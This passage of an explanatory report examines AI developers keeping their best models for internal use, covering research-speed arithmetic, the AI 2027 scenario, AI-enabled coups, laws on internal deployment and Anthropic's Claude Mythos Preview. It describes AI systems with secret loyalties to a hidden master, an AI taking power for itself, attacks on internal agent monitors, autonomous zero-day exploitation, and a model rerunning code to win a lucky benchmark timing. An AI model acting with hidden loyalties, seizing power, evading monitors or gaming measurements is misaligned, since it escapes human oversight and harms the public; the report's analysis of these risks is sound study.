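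If A had released the model, B might have used it to work 1.5 times as fast too, and the two would still be level. Withholding the model would then account for all 4.5 points of A's lead. But A would probably have had the model to itself for some months of testing before release, and the public version might have refused to help with frontier AI research. In either case, withholding would account for less of the lead.

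### Limits on computing power and time

Much AI progress comes from using more chips, whereas in the example a better model can speed up all progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that computing power accounts for half of recent AI progress. If the same is true in the example, 7.5 of the 15 yearly points come from additional computing power, and AI assistance speeds up only the other 7.5. A then gains 18.75 points and B 16.5, so A's lead is 2.25 points instead of 4.5. If B bought enough extra chips to raise its gain from computing power to 10 points, it would finish slightly ahead of A.

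Research also uses a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If a company added millions of AI researchers but no chips, it would have far more ideas than it could test.

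Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around this limit. More efficient algorithms would reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and researchers could catch mistakes before a run began or stop it as soon as the answer was clear. They could also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth as much computing power.

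Small experiments can miss improvements that matter only at a large scale, though. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, performs much better than older designs in large training runs but only slightly better in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model's capability *C* depends on algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *T* as follows:

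*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* above 10 has no effect until the developer gets more chips. In that case, a company with an excellent withheld model could soon have better algorithms than it has the hardware to use.

Withholding a model might even make it harder for a company to afford chips. Cunningham and colleagues include a second feedback loop, in which better models earn more money to spend on computing power. A company that keeps its best model off the market weakens that loop for itself and leaves customers to its competitors. This probably matters less than in an ordinary industry, because investors currently fund much of AI companies' spending.

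Training time is also a limit, because the largest runs can take three months or more and adding researchers doesn't shorten a run already under way. But a developer can keep improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch, or use better algorithms to train a new one more quickly. Davidson and Houlden's broad conclusion stays the same in a version of their simulation where the developer uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs.

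### Work that resists automation

Speeding up one part of a research project speeds up the whole project by less. Suppose a project takes ten weeks: four for programming, three for waiting on experiments and three for deciding what to try. A model that makes programming four times as fast cuts the project to seven weeks, so the team works about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant programming would leave six weeks of work, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. To reach the 2.0 in the two-developer example, the model would also have to help with the experiments or the decisions.

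Those parts may prove harder to automate. People in the field often talk about "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but they still fail most complex debugging problems. Some of the easier gains are also limited. Code that already uses half of what a chip can do can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to produce "growth spurts", which end when progress comes to depend on the parts that AI doesn't help with.

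This limits A's lead only while AI can't do the remaining tasks. If A's next model can choose good experiments as well as write code, a large part of the project speeds up at once. According to Chan and colleagues, a theoretical analysis by Tom Davidson and others found that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. There is little evidence about which tasks will remain hard to automate for long.

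A's lead might also be narrower than its capability score suggests. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in these areas in the near term than in all areas. A might then have a large lead in programming but only a small one in, say, developing medicines, which requires slow tests in the physical world.

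### Leaks and well-equipped rivals

B may also benefit from A's research without access to its model, because researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to friends at other companies. If half of A's 4.5-point advantage reaches B this way during the year, the lead falls to 2.25 points. But knowing how A trained a model doesn't give B the model's weights or the chips to repeat the training, and A's newest ideas are likely to leak last.

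Secrecy can also slow the company that practises it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* extends its model to several organisations and finds that sharing improvements can push the field as a whole past the threshold, even if no organisation would cross it alone. A company that keeps everything to itself might therefore stay further ahead of its rivals while slowing everyone's progress, including its own.

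The most serious objection to the basic example may be that B is unlikely to rely on public models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February 2026 that all the major American laboratories would automate large parts of their research over the same period. Each would then have its own internal models, as in the last two rows of the table, where A's lead over B shrinks to three points or disappears.

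That would help B, but not an organisation that still depends on public models. At 1.2 times the normal speed, such an organisation would gain 18 points while A and B gained about 30. Without their computing power, it would probably gain fewer. Exclusive use could therefore widen the gap between a few companies and everyone else without helping any of those few pull ahead of the others. If progress became self-sustaining, even those companies might not stay close together. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relatively small differences in technical skill could then turn into large differences in capability and power.

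### The scenario in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, turns these ideas into a story. Its leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, concentrates on models that can speed up AI research, to stay ahead of its American competitors and China. When it finishes training its model Agent-1, the public still has only Agent-0. OpenBrain uses Agent-1 to improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI, the same speed-up as A's in the first row of the table. Its competitors are three to nine months behind.

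In the AI 2027 scenario, the company says it is withholding its next model, Agent-2, because of the danger, but it actually wants to concentrate on its own research. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that the scenario's authors don't expect companies to release many models during an intelligence explosion, because they would rather spend the resources on going faster. The public might not have very good AI products while a data centre somewhere was full of superintelligent AIs.

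This is a forecast written as fiction, so its events aren't evidence that a real company would behave this way. Its authors call predicting how superhuman AI would go in 2027 "an impossible task". They also chose a fast pace. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the story fits about six years of AI progress into eight months, and they give roughly a 20% chance that a real intelligence explosion would be faster.

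OpenBrain loses exclusive use of Agent-2 within weeks, when Chinese spies steal the weights. China then starts using the model for its own AI research, while the public still can't use it.

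## How exclusive use could become economic and political power

A technical lead, meaning a better model than anyone else's, doesn't automatically give a company power over other people. Power here means the ability to make people do things they would otherwise refuse to do, or to decide matters that affect them without their agreement. GCHQ was years ahead in cryptography and gained little from it, and the American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin. To gain power, a company with an excellent withheld model would likewise have to turn it into something that other people need or fear.

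### Making money from a model nobody can buy

A developer that withholds a model can still sell what the model produces, such as software or designs, and compete with the businesses that might have been its customers.

Suppose a model can do a day of engineering work for $20 of computing power, and engineering firms charge $1,000 for the same work. If every firm could use the model, they would undercut one another until their clients got most of the saving. If only the developer could use it, the developer could charge $900, win the clients and keep $880 after paying for computing power. But it would also need insurance, licensed engineers to sign the drawings, and clients who trusted it. It also couldn't use the same chips for its own research while they were doing this work.

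Withholding a model also leaves fewer people dependent on its developer. A company can threaten to cut off a bank that relies on its model, but not one that has never used it. In this respect, a popular public model may give its developer more leverage than a secret one.

Stix and colleagues worry that a company could gain power before anyone outside notices. In their scenario, an intelligence explosion inside one developer gives it less and less reason to sell its best models, some of which it may only ever use in-house. Its economic power then grows without outside restraint, which could disrupt democracy gradually or abruptly. They think the concerns would be much the same if a government took over the company.

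This scenario assumes that outsiders can see very little and that no governance measures are in place. Stix and colleagues propose measures that would change both, including limits on which employees may use a model, an internal board to oversee its use, and confidential reports to government agencies on what it can do.

The assumption about visibility is more plausible for the technical stage than for the economic one. A model that improves its developer's training code may leave no trace outside the company. But a company taking over an industry would be visible to its customers, its competitors, and its suppliers of chips and electricity. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. Listed companies must publish accounts, so investors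 would see a sudden rise in income, though they might not be able to tell that an internal model had caused it. By then the company might be hard to restrain.

### Acting without the cooperation of many

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), the best-known account of the political danger, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. It identifies heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the most likely to try. The AI it considers would surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks.

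Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to carry out orders. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB all backed a coup in Moscow. It collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could have done the soldiers' jobs, the plotters would not have needed the soldiers' consent.

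*AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three things that would make a coup more likely. Leaders of institutions might replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone might build a secret loyalty into AI systems that other people use, such as military drones that obey their official commanders until a hidden master tells them not to. Or a few people might gain exclusive access to AI capabilities useful for seizing power.

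Of the three problems, only exclusive access can result directly from withholding a model. The two loyalty problems depend on whom a system obeys, and both could arise with widely available models. Exclusive access can be dangerous even if the model has no unusual loyalties and simply helps whoever is using it, because nobody else has a comparable model to defend themselves with. An audit might find a secret loyalty, but it would not prevent exclusive access. To address exclusive access, Davidson and colleagues recommend that frontier systems be shared with several stakeholders and that governments buy critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

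Power could become concentrated in one laboratory that gets far ahead of the others, or in a few people inside a leading laboratory who alone can use its best model. Security rules can make the second problem worse. Meta's policy of limiting a high-risk model to a core research team would have made the model harder to steal or misuse, but it would also have left fewer employees able to notice what their colleagues were doing with it.

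### What else the holder would need

Anyone trying to seize a country with an AI model would also need computing power, money, legal authority, physical force, and either willing staff or machines that can replace them.

| Requirement | Observed by late 2026 | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Leading developers run their models on a very large scale | One developer runs enough copies to replace much of a government's workforce |
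| Money | Investors give AI companies tens of billions of dollars | A company becomes so rich that governments can't restrain it |
| Legal authority | Developers decide who may use their models | A leader uses AI to escape legal limits on public office |
| Physical force | Models under test have broken into other companies' computers | A model captures a state's weapons, or a company builds an AI-controlled army |
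| Loyal staff | AI does a growing share of developers' research | AI replaces the people who could refuse to take part |

How much of this is missing depends on who tries to seize power and how. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes. Plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

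A technology executive who wanted to build an army would need factories and explosives as well as designs, and would have to hide them from a state that already had an army. Taking over the state's own forces by hacking would require weapons that can fight without human crews, and most still can't. A head of state would face the fewest obstacles, having legal authority and command of the armed forces already. This suggests that exclusive access is more dangerous when a political leader has it, or when a leader and a company work together. Some developers already have government customers, so companies and governments already have ties.

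The argument depends on AI replacing people who could refuse to cooperate, and nobody has yet observed this on the scale required. AI companies still need their engineers. Word of the companies' internal debates also reached Mills, the kind of leak a conspirator would fear.

A reader of *AI-enabled coups* commented that a person who seized power this way would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. If the system had goals of its own, it could take power for itself. This risk should deter a careful plotter, but it makes a reckless plotter's attempt worse for everyone else.

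### Mathematics from unreleased models

The clearest real case of an exclusive ability comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unnamed, unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 groups of related results and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. On average, each result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a commercial OpenAI product. OpenAI said it was working to release the model but gave no date.

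Outsiders have checked some of these results much more thoroughly than others. About 42% of the main ones came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

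One of the most important results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. It states that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a proof of a weaker statement, that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Number theorists have since worked through the argument. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), one of them called it a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas.

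On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. He had developed the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean code, with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the theorem experts had already vetted for Mathlib, and several separate programs checked the proof itself.

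An error is therefore very unlikely, but people don't yet understand the proof. Alpöge acknowledges that he hasn't mastered the parts Claude worked out. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, has not decided whether to award it to him. He also claims a more general version of the hypothesis, which the certificate does not mention.

It is less clear that this ability was exclusive. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, but the outlet's earlier article, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that his announcement did not specify the version. Anthropic did have unreleased models that were good at this kind of work. In August, it announced that an "unreleased research version of Claude" had proved that at least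 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from 41.6%.

### Publishing the results and keeping the tool

OpenAI gave away hundreds of results but kept the model that produced them. This is some evidence against the fear that a company with an exclusive ability will keep everything it produces. It also counts against the idea that such abilities will stay hidden, because OpenAI was eager to advertise this one. Exclusive use can also be brief. Quartz (2026) reported in August that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten longstanding problems, and OpenAI began releasing the model about a month later.

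But a developer gives up unusually little by publishing a proof. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical application, and solving it brings a company prestige that helps it attract staff and customers. A better training method, a profitable trading strategy or an unknown flaw in a rival's software would lose much of its value if published. The publication of proofs is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do with results like those. OpenAI also did not publish the problems its model had failed to solve, though Sutherland thinks it should, so outsiders saw only a selection of the results.

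Anyone can use Lean to check a proof without access to the model, but Lean can't show how the model found the proof. OpenAI said nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, responded that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

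A company may also have some control over when a discovery becomes public. Alpöge found his proof late on a Sunday and asked Anthropic's chief executive about announcing it. He published it that Friday, a day after the company's shares began trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as writing that "there was a constraint to respect" and that a cynical reading of the timing would be wrong. The five-day delay did no harm here, but a similar delay in disclosing a serious security flaw might.

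OpenAI has gained some power over mathematicians. It can choose which of their open questions to answer, and may answer them before people who have spent years on them. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics that New Savanna (2026) discusses, had already warned that companies might favour questions that suit AI over questions that deepen understanding, and that this would disadvantage researchers who lacked access to the tools or chose not to use them. OpenAI has offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models, but such an offer doesn't cover unreleased models.

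Some mathematicians distrust AI companies. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that Alessandro Masullo, who released his own incomplete proof of the hypothesis on the same day as Alpöge, avoided AI partly because he did not fully trust it with his ideas. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics described OpenAI's October release as a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. Mathematicians are free to stop, which shows how limited this power is, and they can get some of the same help elsewhere. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), Meta announced that its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window.

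People disagree about whether such results bring the abilities described in *AI-Enabled Coups* any closer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, compared the Riemann proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers this possible but suggests that the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. There is good reason to doubt that it extends to political strategy, because no computer can reliably check in advance whether an army will obey an order, the way it can reject faulty arguments when a model tries thousands of them in mathematics.

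## Laws on models used only inside a company, 2025–2027

Company safety frameworks leave most decisions about internal use to the company. California, New York and the European Union have laws that cover some of this use, even if the company never releases the model.

These laws mostly require companies to assess risks and disclose information. A company that must report on a withheld model can still use it as much as it likes without giving anyone else access. Limiting internal use, for example by capping how long a company can use a model before offering it to others, would directly reduce the advantage of exclusive access. None of these laws sets such a cap, though the first version of New York's law restricted dangerous internal uses.

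| Law | When it covers internal use | Main duties | Who receives the information | What the public sees | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer has trained or begun training a very large model and has revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework that covers internal use; summarise risk assessments every three months | Office of Emergency Services | The framework, with redactions, but not the summaries | 1 January 2026 |
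| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same, and register with the state | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The framework and a list of registered developers, but not the summaries | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably when the developer builds the model into a system for its own use in the EU | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Little about unreleased models | 2 August 2025 |

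### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law in September 2025. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, even if they never release it. Most of the law's duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer can avoid some public disclosure under California's SB 53 by letting only its employees use a model. Before deploying a model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deployment as making a model available to a third party.

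A large developer's published framework must describe how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, and how it protects unreleased weights. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

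The bill originally required more, but legislators changed it to address opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They moved risk assessments of internal models from public disclosure to the confidential summaries, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

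"Catastrophic risk" means a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition does not cover a developer's growing lead over competitors, so a summary could omit such a lead and still be complete and accurate.

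The hypothetical developer described earlier withholds a cyber model, lets a government test it and gives one bank access. The government's tests do not count as deployment, because the law excludes access whose main purpose is evaluation. The bank's use does count, so the developer must publish a transparency report before the bank starts. Sharing the model with a single customer therefore requires more public disclosure than keeping it in-house, which slightly favours in-house use. This probably has little effect on companies that already publish such reports.

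SB 53 also makes companies' voluntary promises partly enforceable. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework, including any limits it contains on internal use. But the developer can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty, $1 million, is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company subject to it.

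The state may also learn about internal use from incident reports. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so this rule may not require a developer to report that spies stole a withheld model. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, but only if their job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

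### New York's two versions

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was considerably stricter about internal use. It defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it available to others, and prohibited large developers from deploying one if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

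On a plain reading, the original Act would have limited what a company could do with its own model. Its definition of deployment excluded training, developing or evaluating the model, and evaluating other frontier models, but did not clearly exclude using the model to build its successor. If that use created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop it. Developers would also have had to describe how they tested whether someone could use the model to create another frontier model in a way that increased that risk.

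Hochul objected that the bill placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Counsel Stack's *§ 1424* (2026) lists the original Act as effective from 19 March, so the stricter rule may have been in effect for eight days.

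The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes most of its wording from California's law. It again defines deployment as giving a third party access, and it no longer bans unreasonably risky deployment. Large developers must publish a framework and send confidential summaries about internal use to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

New York's version is stricter in a few respects. A developer needs the office's agreement to report less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to inform the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The office can send summaries about internal use to other government bodies and can consider requiring further reports. Penalties reach $3 million for repeated violations.

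The Act also prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The Act doesn't give the office power to reject a filing because the model is dangerous or because only the developer can use it.

### When a model reaches the EU market

The EU AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone connects it to something like a chat window or programming tools. Companies can "place on the market" either a model or a system, which roughly means making it available to others for the first time. They can also put a system "into service", which includes supplying it for their own use.

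It is unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models. Its provision on who is covered mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market, so a developer could argue that the rules do not apply to a model it keeps to itself.

Kwon and Casper, drawing on an analysis by Matteo Pistillo, think the Act probably covers most models that companies use internally. They rely on Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, which treats a model as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Engineers arguably do this when they connect an unreleased model to the company's code and computers and use it for their work. The use would probably have to take place in the EU, so the Act might not cover a model used only by staff in San Francisco.

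Recital 97 also contains an exception that Kwon and Casper don't discuss. The duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer might argue that its research model is not essential to anything it sells, but the AI Office could reply that the model writes the code and training data for the company's next product. Recitals guide how courts interpret a law but do not create binding rules by themselves, so it remains uncertain whether such a model would be exempt.

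Two research exemptions seem less useful to a developer. One covers systems built and used solely for scientific research, such as a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial AI development would not qualify. They also think the other exemption, which covers research and testing before a system is placed on the market or put into service, ends once internal use begins.

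The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, throughout a model's life. They also agree to develop or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Of the three regimes' rules, this comes closest to limiting internal use, but the companies define what is acceptable, so a company that considered its model safe could keep it for its own use indefinitely.

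Signatories must also give the AI Office a detailed report on each model they place on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. According to Kwon and Casper, if a model stayed inside the company, the office would mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because a model that legally counts as placed on the market should presumably need the detailed report too. If a company uses a model internally for a year before releasing it, the AI Office might not learn about that use until the year is over.

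### Three gaps in oversight

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper compared these rules with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They checked whether each text covered internal use, whether its assessments could keep up with changing systems, and what regulators could find out. They found gaps in all three areas. Because they studied legal texts, their findings are not evidence that companies have used these gaps.

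It is often unclear which internal uses the rules cover. The Senate bill would prohibit developers from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition would not stop a company from using a model in-house. In California and New York, it is unclear what counts as using a model "extensively".

Assessments can also go out of date quickly. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, even though the company considered each change too small to report. Customers might complain if a product changed that often, but a company may face no such pressure to keep an internal system stable.

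Finally, regulators may not know what to ask about. The Senate bill would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know that the company had a model worth examining. New York's register will list the companies but not their internal models. Both states will receive summaries that they cannot independently check. By contrast, US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data.

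Kwon and Casper suggest that rules could apply once a company relies on a model for important work, whatever the company calls that work. Regulators would still have to trust the company's description. A limit on the total computing power a company could use to run a model before complying with the rules would be easier to verify, but might miss a small, dangerous project.

### What companies could disclose

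Neither state specifies what the summaries must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes a list of questions in four categories. The questions also cover models that are on sale if the developer uses them for sensitive work such as AI research or maintaining its training systems.

| Category | What companies would disclose |
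|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; their scores on tests of AI research skills; their share of the computing power the company uses to run models internally |
| Usage | What the models do; how long they work without human direction; how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models; how it tests its safeguards; how the models score on tests for misalignment |
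| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits; who has access; how it responds to worrying behaviour; how it updates its rules |

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They would publish a general account and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Some secrecy is reasonable because a description of a company's monitoring could help someone evade it. Publishing the share of computing power that goes to internal models might also make rivals rush to catch up.

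The answers would be hard to verify. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because regulators can later consult the companies' published frameworks. But that record is useful only if someone discovers what happened. Outside testing is more convincing. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on the risks of internal use. SB 53 does not require companies to allow such access.

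Charnock and colleagues chose four priorities for companies that cannot answer every question: the gap between internal and public capabilities, the safeguards, human review of changes to the training process, and the behaviour the company monitors. The capability gap would be especially useful for judging whether withholding models concentrates power. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, which would help show how long a company had kept it to itself, but left the question out as a lower priority.

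## Claude Mythos Preview and access for chosen partners, April–June 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April, it announced the model and said it did not plan to release it to the public. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a blog post about the model's cyber skills had leaked through human error before the announcement.

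Anthropic gave about 50 chosen organisations limited use of Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, to secure their software. Anthropic itself had full use of the model. The public had no access to a model of this class until June, when Anthropic released one with safeguards.

### Why Anthropic withheld it

Early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities in Claude Mythos Preview, so for the first time Anthropic set aside 24 hours to check a model for misaligned behaviour before staff could use it widely, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Later tests showed that the model could, without human help, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in major operating systems and web browsers.

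The same skill lets Claude Mythos Preview help some people repair software and others break into it. Anthropic withheld the model mainly because it feared that general release would help attackers too much. It thought the risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons would stay low even if everyone had the model.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave examples of flaws the model had found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

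Most of this evidence came from Anthropic, and a company gets good publicity from calling its product too dangerous to sell. Willison (2026) made that point in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, but thought the caution was justified. He looked up the OpenBSD flaw and found a fix dated 25 March, surrounded by code about 27 years old. He also quoted Anthropic's results from a test on known flaws in Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, had turned the flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

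Anthropic withheld the model although no rule required it to, and it was free to reverse the decision. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. The concentration argument, by contrast, starts from rules that stop companies from releasing dangerous models.

### What partners could do with it

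Anthropic called its access programme Project Glasswing. Eleven organisations joined at launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Anthropic promised the partners up to $100 million of free use, or about $2 million each if 50 organisations shared it equally. After that they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

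The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without the source code, and simulate attacks on their systems. JPMorganChase could therefore use the model to attack its own payment software but not to design a trading strategy.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic worked with the US government and others before the expansion, but described the selection of partners as its own.

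Even then, only about 200 organisations had access or were about to get it. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

### What Anthropic kept for itself

Unlike its partners, Anthropic could use Mythos Preview for any kind of work, retrain it, and use a version without safeguards in testing. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes staff using the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom and less human involvement than earlier models had.

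The restriction to cybersecurity mattered most for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which build their own AI models. They could use Mythos Preview to check their code but not to speed up their AI research. Anthropic kept that use for itself, and it is the use most central to the concentration argument.

It is harder to say how much the model helped Anthropic's research. In one test, it made a program for training a language model run 52 times as fast, compared with 34 times for Opus 4.6. Anthropic estimates that a person would need four to eight hours to achieve even a fourfold improvement. But the model also made errors that a researcher would be unlikely to make. While trying to speed up some code, it ran about 160 further experiments, mostly rerunning the same code to get a faster measurement by chance.

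Anthropic asked 18 employees whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this had made its overall progress less than twice as fast.

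These figures are rough and come from Anthropic itself. They compare using Mythos Preview with using no AI, so they overstate what the company gained over using its older models. Anthropic acknowledged that it was less confident that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automated research than it had been for any earlier model. It attributed the model's jump in ability to human researchers, but any contribution Mythos Preview made to its successors would show up only later.

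### One model, two names

In June Anthropic began selling one model under two names. The public gets Fable, which has strict safeguards, and vetted users get Mythos, which has some of those safeguards lifted. A government order suspended access to the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that same month. Newer pairs followed, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dates the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November.

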